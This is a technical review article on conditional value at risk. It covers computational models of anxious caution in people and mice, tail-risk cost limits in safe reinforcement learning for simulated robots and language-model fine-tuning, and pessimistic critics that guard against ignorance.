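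This is a plausible account of worry that finds solutions, but chronic worry often finds none. Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* describes worriers as planning around threats when doing so only harms them, possibly because they have poor control over when to plan. Worry also may not always lead to avoidance. *Exploring the unexplored* (Witte, Wise and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a catalyst for exploration in anxiety and depression.

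A low α and a distrust of later choices can produce identical scores. Suppose each exit in the three rooms now fails 4% of the time, and a failed exit sends the agent into the next room. With α = 0.1, nested CVaR treats each 4% chance of failure as 40%.

| Room | Mean, 4% failures | Best–worst mixture, w = 0.6, reliable exits | Nested CVaR, 4% failures | Fixed or precommitted CVaR from that room, 4% failures |
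|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Middle | −0.016 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.16 |
| First | −0.0006 | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.006 |

Nested CVaR matches the best–worst mixture in every room. The other two forms produce just as much caution beside the danger, but almost none two rooms away.

The three forms of CVaR would therefore produce different kinds of anxious behaviour. The nested agent, which quit at the start in the lava grid, resembles a person who turns down a party invitation. The fixed agent, which turned back after a slip, resembles someone who leaves the party after one awkward conversation. The precommitted agent resembles someone who stays through the awkward moments they had expected. Gagne and Dayan describe the precommitted agent's growing caution after good luck as a justified form of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that bad luck is due after a run of good luck.

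Worry compounds from step to step only in the nested form. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people may become extremely cautious because they view a problem as a long series of steps and fear the worst at each one. If so, encouraging them to consider the whole sequence at once should make them less cautious.

However, a player who stops early isn't necessarily using nested CVaR. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd calculated in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* that the precommitted agent is more cautious than the nested one in the balloon task. The precommitted agent's α falls with every pump the balloon survives, because each survival is good luck. An anxious player who cashes out early could therefore be following nested or precommitted CVaR, or could simply expect to pump once too often.

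### Risk aversion that looked like habit

The main human data behind the CVaR account come from the two-step task. On each of 200 trials, a player chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage the rest of the time. The player then chooses between two more options, each of which gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time.

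Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people who had responded on every trial of an earlier online study. In their model, a player estimates each option's reward rate and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty falls when the player tries the option and grows when they don't. The player scores each option by the CVaR of its possible reward rates.

The model fitted slightly better on average than one that used only the mean, with a Bayesian information criterion of 368.8 against 371.5 (lower is better). It fitted better for only 40.2% of the players, but the improvement was large for many of those players, and many had an estimated α below 0.2.

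Their caution had previously looked like perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its value. Suppose a player estimates a familiar option's reward rate at 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a neglected option's at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A player who uses the means switches to the neglected option. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a player with α = 0.1 scores the familiar option at about 0.22 and the neglected one at about 0.15, and so stays with the familiar one. In a simulation of a losing streak, the risk-neutral agent switched on trial 10, and increasingly cautious agents switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. When Gagne and Dayan fitted a risk-neutral model to simulated cautious players, the estimates wrongly indicated perseveration and slow learning. In the real data, some perseveration remained after Gagne and Dayan allowed for caution.

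This model includes uncertainty about the reward rates but not the chance involved in each reward, so a player who knew that an option gave a reward exactly half the time would value it at 0.5 with any α. The result is therefore evidence that some people avoid options whose reward rates they are unsure of, which is different from avoiding a gamble with known odds. Gagne and Dayan also didn't test whether the cautious players were more anxious.

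### Are anxious people more averse to risk?

In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017) compared 25 people with generalised anxiety disorder with 23 healthy controls. On some trials, participants chose between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger gain or nothing. On others, they chose between a sure £0 and an even chance of winning or losing money. Participants always knew the odds and no choice affected the next, so neither ignorance of the odds nor doubt about later choices could explain the results.

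Charpentier and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which a gain of x is valued at x^ρ and losses count λ times as heavily as gains. A lower ρ means more aversion to risk. Anxious patients had a lower ρ than controls (0.56 against 0.88, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale), but λ was about 2 in both groups. They concluded that anxiety involves greater aversion to risk but not to loss.

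*Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines* (Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès, 2025) found the opposite of what Charpentier and colleagues had reported. It used an online version of the task with 54 people who had high anxiety scores and 61 who had low ones. The risk-aversion parameter ρ was nearly the same in the two groups (0.95 and 0.92), but the loss-aversion parameter λ was higher in the anxious group (2.54 against 2.13). The sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a difference in risk aversion as large as the one in the earlier study.

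The two parameters are easier to compare when converted into money. In this model, an even chance of £20 or nothing is worth £20 × 0.5^(1/ρ), and the win needed to balance an equally likely loss of £1 is £λ^(1/ρ). The groups' average parameters give roughly these amounts:

| Study and group | Value of an even chance of £20 or nothing | Win needed to balance a £1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Charpentier and colleagues: patients | £5.90 | £3.50 |
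| Charpentier and colleagues: controls | £9.10 | £2.30 |
| Ferrari and colleagues: high anxiety | £9.60 | £2.70 |
| Ferrari and colleagues: low anxiety | £9.40 | £2.30 |

In both studies, the anxious group needed a larger win before they would risk a loss. The results differ for gambles in which the worst outcome is winning nothing. A readout that gives extra weight to the worse outcome, whether that is a loss or winning nothing, should make anxious people more cautious in both kinds of gamble. The results of Charpentier and colleagues fit this prediction, but those of Ferrari and colleagues don't. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that patients may overestimate the probability of the worse outcome.

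Neither study settles the matter. In the patient study, 13 of the 25 patients were also depressed, and all participants had to remember pictures of faces or objects while they gambled. Ferrari and colleagues studied people from the general population, told them to win as much as possible, and showed them the result of every gamble, all of which could have reduced differences in risk aversion. Their finding on loss aversion depended on fitting the two groups separately, and it disappeared when they measured anxiety with a different questionnaire. They cite another study that found more loss aversion but no more risk aversion in anxious people, and two that found no link between anxiety and risk-taking. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate link between fear and risk aversion, with large differences between studies.

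Tasks in which people learn the outcomes themselves have given more consistent results, although the correlations are weak. In *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, Lin and Dolan (2024) modelled people as learning a distribution of outcomes and then evaluating it with CVaR. In two samples, people who evaluated the distribution more cautiously were more prone to rumination, or dwelling on negative thoughts, which is common in both anxiety and depression. The journal has since published a correction.

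Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans*, had people choose repeatedly between two card decks and analysed data from 49 of them. When the decks had equal means, people with higher anxiety and depression scores were less drawn to the more variable deck (a correlation of −0.31). Participants saw a card from both decks after each choice, so the hot stove effect can't explain the difference.

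But Lin and colleagues attribute this preference to unequal learning rather than a cautious readout. The two-rate rule fitted best among the models they compared. In brain scans, activity in the habenula and the ventral tegmental area became more strongly opposed after worse-than-expected outcomes, especially in people who learned more from them. This fits the mouse experiment in which destroying the habenula produced optimistic values, although the scans can't show that the habenula caused the bias. So similar choices fit a CVaR readout in one study and unequal learning rates in another.

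### Mice and a new object

An animal that meets something unfamiliar must rely on its prior beliefs about danger. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the behaviour of 26 mice that found a new object in a familiar arena. At first the mice approached cautiously, nose first with the tail behind. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to a confident approach with the tail exposed, and then lost interest. Five "intermediate" mice also switched but kept visiting at the same rate, and nine "timid" mice never switched.

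In the model, a mouse imagines that a predator might detect it and that the danger grows the longer it stays near the object. Each safe visit lowers its estimate of the danger. Curiosity draws the mouse towards the object, falls while the mouse explores, and recovers while it is away. The mouse weighs the danger against its curiosity using nested CVaR.

The timid mice had a lower fitted α than the brave ones, and a stronger and more rigid expectation of danger. There was no predator to avoid, but they made only short visits. These taught them little about whether longer visits were safe, and their curiosity ran out while they were still afraid.

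Shen and Dayan couldn't tell how much of this timidity came from α and how much from beliefs. A mouse with an α of 0.5 that thinks a predator will catch it 10% of the time behaves like a risk-neutral mouse that thinks the chance is 20%. The model fitted equally well when every mouse was risk neutral and only their beliefs differed. It couldn't fit the full range of behaviour when the mice shared the same beliefs and only α differed, because a single number can't describe a mouse that considers medium visits safe and long ones dangerous.

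Another group of nine mice had already encountered the object elsewhere. Their fitted α was higher than that of the brave mice in the main group, which is odd if α is a stable trait. A simpler explanation is that these mice had learned that the object was harmless, and that their higher fitted α partly reflects this knowledge.

### Telling a cautious readout from an accurate fear

The mouse results make beliefs the simpler explanation, and beliefs about danger can be correct. Shen and Dayan note that fish from waters with many predators keep further away when they inspect a predator. These fish may have learned or inherited an accurate estimate of the danger, though an observer who saw only the distance might consider them overcautious. People who doubt that they will choose well later may also be right. Someone who freezes in emergencies is right to avoid situations that could lead to one,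 so researchers have to measure how well anxious people choose later on before calling their doubts unrealistic.

One test is to ask people to estimate the odds separately from making their choices, ideally with a reward for accuracy. Someone with a cautious readout should estimate the odds correctly and still avoid the gamble. Someone with pessimistic beliefs should overestimate the chance of a bad outcome, and someone who lives in a dangerous world should give a high but accurate estimate.

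A second test is to force the agent to gain experience. Shen and Dayan expect forced exposure to make timid mice confident sooner, and they point out that risk aversion should still affect behaviour once learning is complete. A perfectly safe arena wouldn't reveal this effect, because once a mouse knows that the chance of attack is zero, a low α makes no difference and every mouse should become bold. The experiment therefore needs a small, lasting danger. If the true chance of a mild punishment is 5%, a risk-neutral mouse that began with an exaggerated fear should eventually act on 5%, while a mouse with an α of 0.5 should continue to act as if the chance were 10%.

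Even lasting avoidance could come from values the agent stored under an earlier belief, as in the account of relapse by Zorowitz and colleagues, rather than from a cautious readout. Testing the agent in a new situation with known odds would help distinguish the two, because only a cautious readout would affect its choices there.

The three rooms provide a third test, because the theories make different predictions when nothing depends on chance. If people have practised using the exits until they know the exits always work, a low α gives them no reason to stay out of the first room. Those who still turn down a small payment for entering are probably unsure what they themselves will do once inside.

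## Critics that guard against bad luck in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers have to infer whether an anxious animal has a cautious readout, but engineers can build one into an agent and measure what it does. In safe reinforcement learning, they often apply it to harm instead of reward. At each step, the agent receives a reward for progress on its task and a separate cost for harm, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in a hazardous area. It then tries to solve a constrained problem:

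maximise mean total reward, subject to mean total cost ≤ d

The designer sets the limit d. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main framework for safe reinforcement learning, because with a single reward signal the designer must decide in advance how much harm to accept for a given amount of progress.

### What a limit on the mean allows

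McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route earns more reward, but in 15% of episodes a guard stands on it. Passing the guard's spot costs 20 when the guard is there and 2 otherwise. The long route always costs 4. For costs, CVaR is the average of the highest share α of outcomes instead of the lowest.

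| Route | Possible costs | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 (85%), 20 (15%) | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A limit of 5 on the mean cost allows either route, so the agent takes the short one, whereas a limit of 5 on CVaR allows only the long route. If the guard appears in only 10% of episodes, the short route's mean cost falls to 3.8, and an agent that considers only averages then has no reason to take the long route.

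A limit on the mean restricts the worst episodes a little, because costs can't be negative. If the mean is at most 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average at most 25/0.1 = 250. A limit of 25 on CVaR at α = 0.1 caps that average at 25. It also means that no more than a tenth of episodes can cost over 25, since otherwise every episode in the worst tenth would exceed 25, and so would their average.

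Trained agents can meet a limit on mean cost and still have disastrous episodes. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) had a simulated robot drive to a goal past a hazardous area, with mean cost limited to 15. The robot met the limit with a mean of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8, so nearly all the harm fell in one episode in ten. A robot with no limit had a higher mean cost of 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged only 56.5. In this test, limiting the mean therefore made the worst episodes two and a half times as bad. The figures come from only three training runs per method.

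### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), limits CVaR instead. It extends soft actor-critic, a common method that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random so that it continues to explore. The agent stores its experience in a memory and learns from random samples of it. Each round of learning has five steps:

1. A reward critic updates its estimate of the mean return of each action. The algorithm trains two copies and uses the lower estimate, because learned values tend to come out too high.
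2. A cost critic updates its estimate of the whole distribution of future cost.
3. The algorithm computes the CVaR of that distribution, Γ, at the designer's chosen α.
4. The actor shifts towards actions with a high score, where score = mean return − κΓ, apart from the exploration bonus.
5. The multiplier κ rises if Γ is above the limit and falls if it is below.

In simplified form, the last step is

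κ ← max(0, κ + η(Γ − d))

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the short route in the maze earns 8, the long one earns 2, κ starts at 0.2 and η is 0.01. The short route scores 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the long one 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, so the agent takes the short route. Its CVaR is 15 above the limit, which adds 0.15 to κ at each update. After two updates κ is 0.5, the short route scores −2 and the long one 0, and the agent switches. An agent with α = 1, which is an ordinary mean-limited agent, would see a cost of 4.7 on the short route. Its multiplier would drift down to zero, and it would never switch.

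The multiplier can also overshoot. On the long route, the CVaR is 1 below the limit, so κ slowly falls until the agent chooses the short route again. Real agents change their behaviour more gradually, but the adjustment can still be unstable. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that a simulated four-legged robot with an adjusting multiplier finished training with a return of −628, while robots with a fixed multiplier averaged 2,656. However, they trained only one robot with the adjusting multiplier.

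The 2021 algorithm assumes that future cost follows a bell curve, so its cost critic learns only a mean and a variance. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is then the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. Tetteh and Fleming give an example where this assumption would fail. If 90 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and the other 10 each have a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true value is 100. An agent with a CVaR limit of 80 would therefore count this behaviour as safe.

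In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) replaced the bell curve with an implicit quantile network, which estimates the CVaR of cost from the highest cost quantiles. They compared the versions in a toy game where costs formed two clusters. At α = 0.1, only the quantile version stayed within the limit.

A designer would probably want to limit the CVaR of an episode's total cost, but neither version does exactly that. WCSAC applies the same α and the same limit at every state, which is the fixed form of CVaR. It counts only future cost, so an agent that has already used up most of its allowance doesn't become more careful. It also discounts that future cost. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5 if cost arrives evenly. A cost of 1 on each of 25 consecutive steps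 has a discounted total of 22 if it starts now, but only 0.15 if it starts in 500 steps.

### Caution about harm and caution about reward

The Atari programs of Dabney and colleagues and the lava-grid agents of Gagne and Dayan applied CVaR to reward. Doing so can lead to the opposite choice from a CVaR limit on cost. Suppose a delivery robot can take either a road, where it always earns 10 but causes an accident with a cost of 100 on one trip in ten, or a canal, where it earns 0 or 16 with equal probability and harms nobody.

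| Route | Mean reward | CVaR of reward, α = 0.1 | CVaR of cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Canal | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the CVaR of reward takes the road because earnings on the canal are unreliable. If it instead maximises mean reward with a CVaR limit of 25 on cost, it takes the canal, because neither the mean nor the cost limit penalises unreliable earnings.

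Subtracting harm from the reward reduces the difference, but the result depends on the exchange rate. If each unit of harm takes 0.05 off the reward, the worst tenth of the road's outcomes is worth 5 and the robot still takes the road. At a rate of 0.2, it is worth −10 and the robot switches to the canal. The two approaches mostly agree when only harm varies between outcomes. Even then, a robot with a limit gains nothing from reducing harm once it is within the limit, while a robot that maximises CVaR keeps giving up reward to reduce harm further.

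Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, trained one quantile critic for the task and added a penalty to its training error when the CVaR of recorded safety violations exceeded a threshold. They tested this risk-regularised quantile learning on a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 448 goals with the CVaR penalty, compared with 329 with a penalty on mean violations and 239 with no penalty.

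It was no safer, though. The average violation cost was 0.05 with the CVaR penalty, 0.05 with no penalty and 0.06 with the penalty on the mean. These figures don't support the abstract's mention of fewer collisions. It is also unclear how the penalty could work, because in the published formula it depends on costs already in the robot's memory, which changing the critic can't alter. Two different risk levels gave identical results on every measure, which also suggests that the CVaR part did little.

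### How well tail limits work on simulated robots

The most favourable results for WCSAC come from McCarthy and colleagues. They used PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a robot drives to goals among fixed hazards, with a cost limit of 10. Averaged over ten training runs, SAC-Lagrangian, a mean-limited version of soft actor-critic, earned a reward of 35.1, and its worst half of episodes had an average cost of 25.4. WCSAC earned 33.8, or 4% less, and its worst half had an average cost of 8.7, a reduction of two-thirds. The comparison somewhat overstates WCSAC's advantage, because SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 15.5 and so failed to meet even its own limit.

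WCSAC did worse in the maze. It found the long route in six of ten runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in three of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs, it took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute these failures to overly cautious exploration. Adding optimism to the exploration raised the successes to ten of ten at 15% and eight of ten at 10%.

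An agent can lower its CVaR without handling rare events better. McCarthy and colleagues also had agents control the heating and battery of a building with occasional power cuts, where the cost measured discomfort. WCSAC reduced the CVaR at α = 0.05 from 861 to 700, within the limit of 720, but it reduced the mean by almost as much, from 773 to 623. During the power cuts, it had only 4% fewer temperature violations than SAC-Lagrangian and left 8% more of the energy demand unmet. It seems to have met the limit mainly by keeping the building more comfortable on ordinary days. Its reward was also much worse (−1,418 against −606).

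WCSAC can also fail when its critic is wrong, because the multiplier follows the critic's estimate. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, the bell-curve version's multiplier settled at a small value even though the worst half of the robot's episodes still averaged 38. The quantile version lowered that average to 23, but its reward was 9.2, compared with 19.5 for the bell-curve version.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) address this in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* by adjusting the multiplier according to the CVaR of recent episodes' actual costs. Their algorithm still uses a quantile critic to choose actions. It also trains several reward critics with added random noise (the "Langevin" part), which helps keep their estimates from converging on the same mistakes. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the cost critic's quantiles have a typical error of δ, its CVaR can be wrong by up to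 δ/√α, which is about three times the typical error at α = 0.1 and ten times at α = 0.01.

With a cost limit of 25, Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one tie. In a task where a four-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a mean cost of 3.6, while WCSAC earned 2,846 at a mean cost of 10.6. On PointGoal1, it earned 11.0 at a mean cost of 16.9, while WCSAC earned 5.5 at 3.2. No algorithm met the cost limit of 0.1 in a driving simulator. Keswani and colleagues report only mean costs for these tasks, so their results don't show whether the algorithm controls the tail of the cost distribution.

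Tetteh and Fleming's October 2026 comparison does measure the tail. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 25 or less. On navigation tasks, five standard algorithms that limit mean cost all failed this test, and their ten worst episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. They then tested their own agent, OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile cost critic with optimistic exploration. The table gives averages over three training runs.

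| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: mean cost | OQ-SAC: CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: mean cost | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

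OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three of the four running tasks, but on none of the four navigation tasks. WCSAC was tail-safe on two of the running tasks. On PointPush1, both agents met a mean limit of 25 but were far from tail-safe.

The cost critic's focus on the tail doesn't explain the successes. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced its CVaR with the mean on two running tasks, the agents were still tail-safe. Mean-limited agents could also become tail-safe on running tasks when trained with a stricter limit, though Tetteh and Fleming ran each setting only once. A strict enough mean limit also limits the tail, since a mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees that the worst tenth averages no more than 25.

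Stronger measures also failed on navigation tasks. Across 38 training runs, Tetteh and Fleming tried penalising tail cost, using quantile critics, adding the remaining cost allowance to the state, and having the agent prioritise safety wherever it predicted danger. As they tightened the constraints on PointGoal1, reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130, meaning the agents stopped doing the task but remained dangerous.

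Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit works when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down a little. A navigating robot gets a new random layout each time, and hazards may lie where it needs to go. When the robot had to press buttons among hazards, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the limit. In a single-run test on PointGoal1, OQ-SAC's CVaR rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, and its reward dropped from about 27 to 7 at sixteen. The explanation is plausible, but the successes were all on running tasks and the failures all on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

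Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, seem at first to contradict this. They trained seven methods on five tasks, with five runs each, and some methods had much lower tail costs on navigation. On their version of PointGoal1, a method that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes earned a reward of 17.1, with a worst-case cost of 0.05 per step. A method that limits mean cost earned 18.8, with a worst-case cost of 2.01. WCSAC had the lowest worst-case cost, 0.006, but earned no reward.

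However, Hou and colleagues had replaced the hazards' costs with an artificial one, which was higher for large movements and spiked when the robot's sensor readings were unusually large. A robot could avoid this cost without avoiding hazards, so the results are compatible with Tetteh and Fleming's explanation. The mean-limited method's mean cost was also about 70 times the tail-weighted method's, so the gap between them isn't specific to the tail. Of the 175 trained agents, 18 met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail, which was just the worst of each agent's 20 test episodes.

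Results for the same algorithm also vary a lot between papers. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 7 in Keswani and colleagues' tests and 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's. A new algorithm's advantage over a baseline may depend heavily on who trained the baseline.

### Tail objectives for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model trained on people's preferences between responses scores each response, and training raises the language model's average score. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version, introduced by Chaudhary and colleagues in 2024, that instead raises the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction α of responses. This version applies CVaR to reward, so a useless response counts as much as a harmful one with the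 same score.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measure harm separately, as a cost. Existing methods of this kind limit the average cost of a model's responses. Chittepu and colleagues instead require that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. Every quantile of the new model's cost is then at or below the reference model's. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so it can't be higher either, for any α, and the same holds for every spectral risk measure.

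This avoids choosing a single α, but the standard is relative to the reference model. If that model gives a disastrous response once in a thousand times, the new model may do so equally often. The guarantee also depends on training fully meeting the requirement, and the method optimizes an approximate objective that compares the two cost distributions.

### Harms and situations the critic has never met

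A cost critic can only guard against harms that the cost signal records. If a robot's cost counts contact with hazards but not scratches on the floor, the scratches add nothing to the CVaR at any α. Hou and colleagues' experiments didn't use the robots' original hazard costs in training, so a low tail cost there doesn't mean that the robots avoided hazards.

One response is to learn the cost from people's judgements of which behaviour is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested this on six robot tasks. Its agents' true costs ended up close to the limit, as did those of an agent given the true cost. A rival method probably overestimated the cost, and its agents gave up reward for more safety than the limit required. Learning the cost can therefore make an agent too cautious as well as too bold, and the learned cost still omits harms that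 people don't notice when comparing behaviours.

The critic's estimates also come only from situations in its training data. WCSAC learns which actions are unsafe by taking them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't ensure safety during training. Testing doesn't reliably reveal the dangers that training missed. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never appearing in a 100-episode test. Tetteh and Fleming tested on new layouts but generated them with the same simulator, so their tests wouldn't show how a robot behaves around a kind of hazard it has never encountered.

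A quantile critic outputs a full distribution of costs even in an unfamiliar situation, with no sign that the estimate may be unreliable. Hou and colleagues showed that disagreement among a group of critics can sometimes provide that sign. When they removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics, the predictions for that region differed more than those of critics that had lost as much data but not that region. Agreement doesn't prove safety, though, because all the critics can make the same error.

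## Critics that guard against ignorance

A critic can be pessimistic because an action's outcomes vary, or because the agent has little data about the action. The two kinds of pessimism can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an agent has played the even gamble between 0 and 1 thousands of times. It can also pull a lever that always pays the same amount, but it has never pulled it and doesn't know the amount.

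The agent has five critics that learn by the same rule but start from different random settings. All five estimate the gamble's mean at 0.5. They have no data on the lever, and their estimates of its mean are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Score | Familiar gamble | Untried lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the critics | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| CVaR (α = 0.1) within each critic, then averaged | 0 | 0.5 | Lever |
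| Lowest critic | 0.5 | 0.1 | Gamble |
| CVaR (α = 0.1) of all the critics' predicted outcomes together | 0 | 0.1 | Lever |

An agent that guards only against chance pulls the lever, while one that guards only against ignorance plays the gamble. After a few pulls, all five critics would predict the lever's true payoff, and the second agent would no longer have a reason to avoid the lever. More play would not raise the gamble's CVaR, so the first agent would still avoid the gamble.

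The five estimates for the lever match the values that predictors with τ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 settle on for the even gamble. Someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell whether they came from a familiar gamble or a fixed payoff of unknown size.

### The lower of two estimates

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and a critic's estimate of each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, so it averages 0.5. Temporal-difference learning then passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

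Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found such overestimation in simulated robots and proposed clipped double Q-learning, where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in a given state. Two critics learn from the same target:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' estimates for the action that the actor would take next. In the example, if the agent picks an action using the first critic and then takes the lower of two independent estimates for it, the average estimate falls from 0.5 to −0.25. This is too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far less harmful than overestimation. The actor favors overestimated actions, which spreads their errors, and avoids underestimated ones.

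Although the method is meant to correct a bias, it also penalises ignorance. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rewrites the lower estimate as

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

The lower of two critics' estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them. If both critics estimate the value of the familiar gamble at 0.5, the result is 0.5, however widely the payoffs vary.

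The size of the penalty is hard to adjust. Adding critics makes it stronger, but *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that changing the number of critics didn't improve on published results for standard simulated robots.

Newer studies differ on whether clipping is worth keeping. In *ADDQ* (2025), clipping clearly outperformed a single critic and an unclipped pair, even when the critics learned quantiles. But in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), clipping lowered performance on a hopping task, and other ways of stabilising the critic didn't restore it. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) removes clipping from its large, heavily regularised critics.

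*Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro, 2025) studies actors shrunk to as little as 1% of their usual size. With these smaller actors, the critics' estimates fell too low and the actor collected worse data. Replacing the minimum of the critics' estimates with their mean or maximum often helped, and on the hopping task small actors sometimes beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

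*A Tutorial* (2025) suggests one way to reconcile these results. Overestimation does little harm to an agent that can test its estimates, but it can make a network's weights grow so large that the network stops learning. Normalising or resetting the network may prevent this more directly than clipping does. If so, clipping helped older programs partly by stabilising their training, and newer programs need it less.

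### Penalties for actions missing from the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset, such as a record of an earlier controller's decisions. The actor may come to favour an action that the dataset doesn't contain because the critic overestimates its value. The agent can't discover the mistake by trying the action, as an online agent would.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's training error. In simplified form, the critic minimises

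λ · (average Q of the actor's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions) + ½ · (average squared prediction error)

The designer chooses the weight λ. If the critic stores a separate number for each action, its estimate settles at

Q = target − λ · (actor's share / dataset's share − 1)

The two shares are how often the actor chooses the action in that state and how often the action appears there in the data. Suppose λ = 0.1 and there are two actions, which the actor chooses equally often but which make up 5% and 95% of the data. The rare action's estimated value falls by 0.1 × (50/5 − 1) = 0.9, while the common one's rises by about 0.05. Individual estimates can therefore be too high, but the average over the actor's choices falls by about 0.43. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ, this average is very likely to be at or below the true value. On many benchmark tasks, their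 agents achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

But the penalty depends on an action's share of the data rather than its number of examples. An action that makes up 5% of the data has 5 examples in 100 records and 50,000 in a million, yet λ = 0.1 takes 0.9 off the estimate in both cases. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller λ is enough when there are more data, but the designer has to reduce it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LCB-Q, an alternative that bases the penalty on how many times each action appears in each state in the data. Counting is harder for a robot because it rarely returns to exactly the same state.

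Conservative Q-learning also biases the agent towards whatever behaviour is common in the data, whether good or bad. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the datasets mixed expert and random behaviour, and performance fell as the random share rose.

### The low end of an ensemble

A group of separately trained critics, called an ensemble, gives a more direct measure of ignorance. The agent can score an action by

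mean of the critics − k · (standard deviation of the critics)

With k = 1, the lever scores 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22 and the gamble still scores 0.5. Using the lowest critic's estimate has a similar effect. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that if the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest of N critics lies on average c(N) standard deviations below the mean. This multiplier is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500, so going from ten critics to 500 only roughly doubles the penalty. According to *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022), a method that used the lowest critic beat earlier programs by a wide margin but needed up to 500 critics on some datasets. A later version needed far fewer because it trained the critics to differ.

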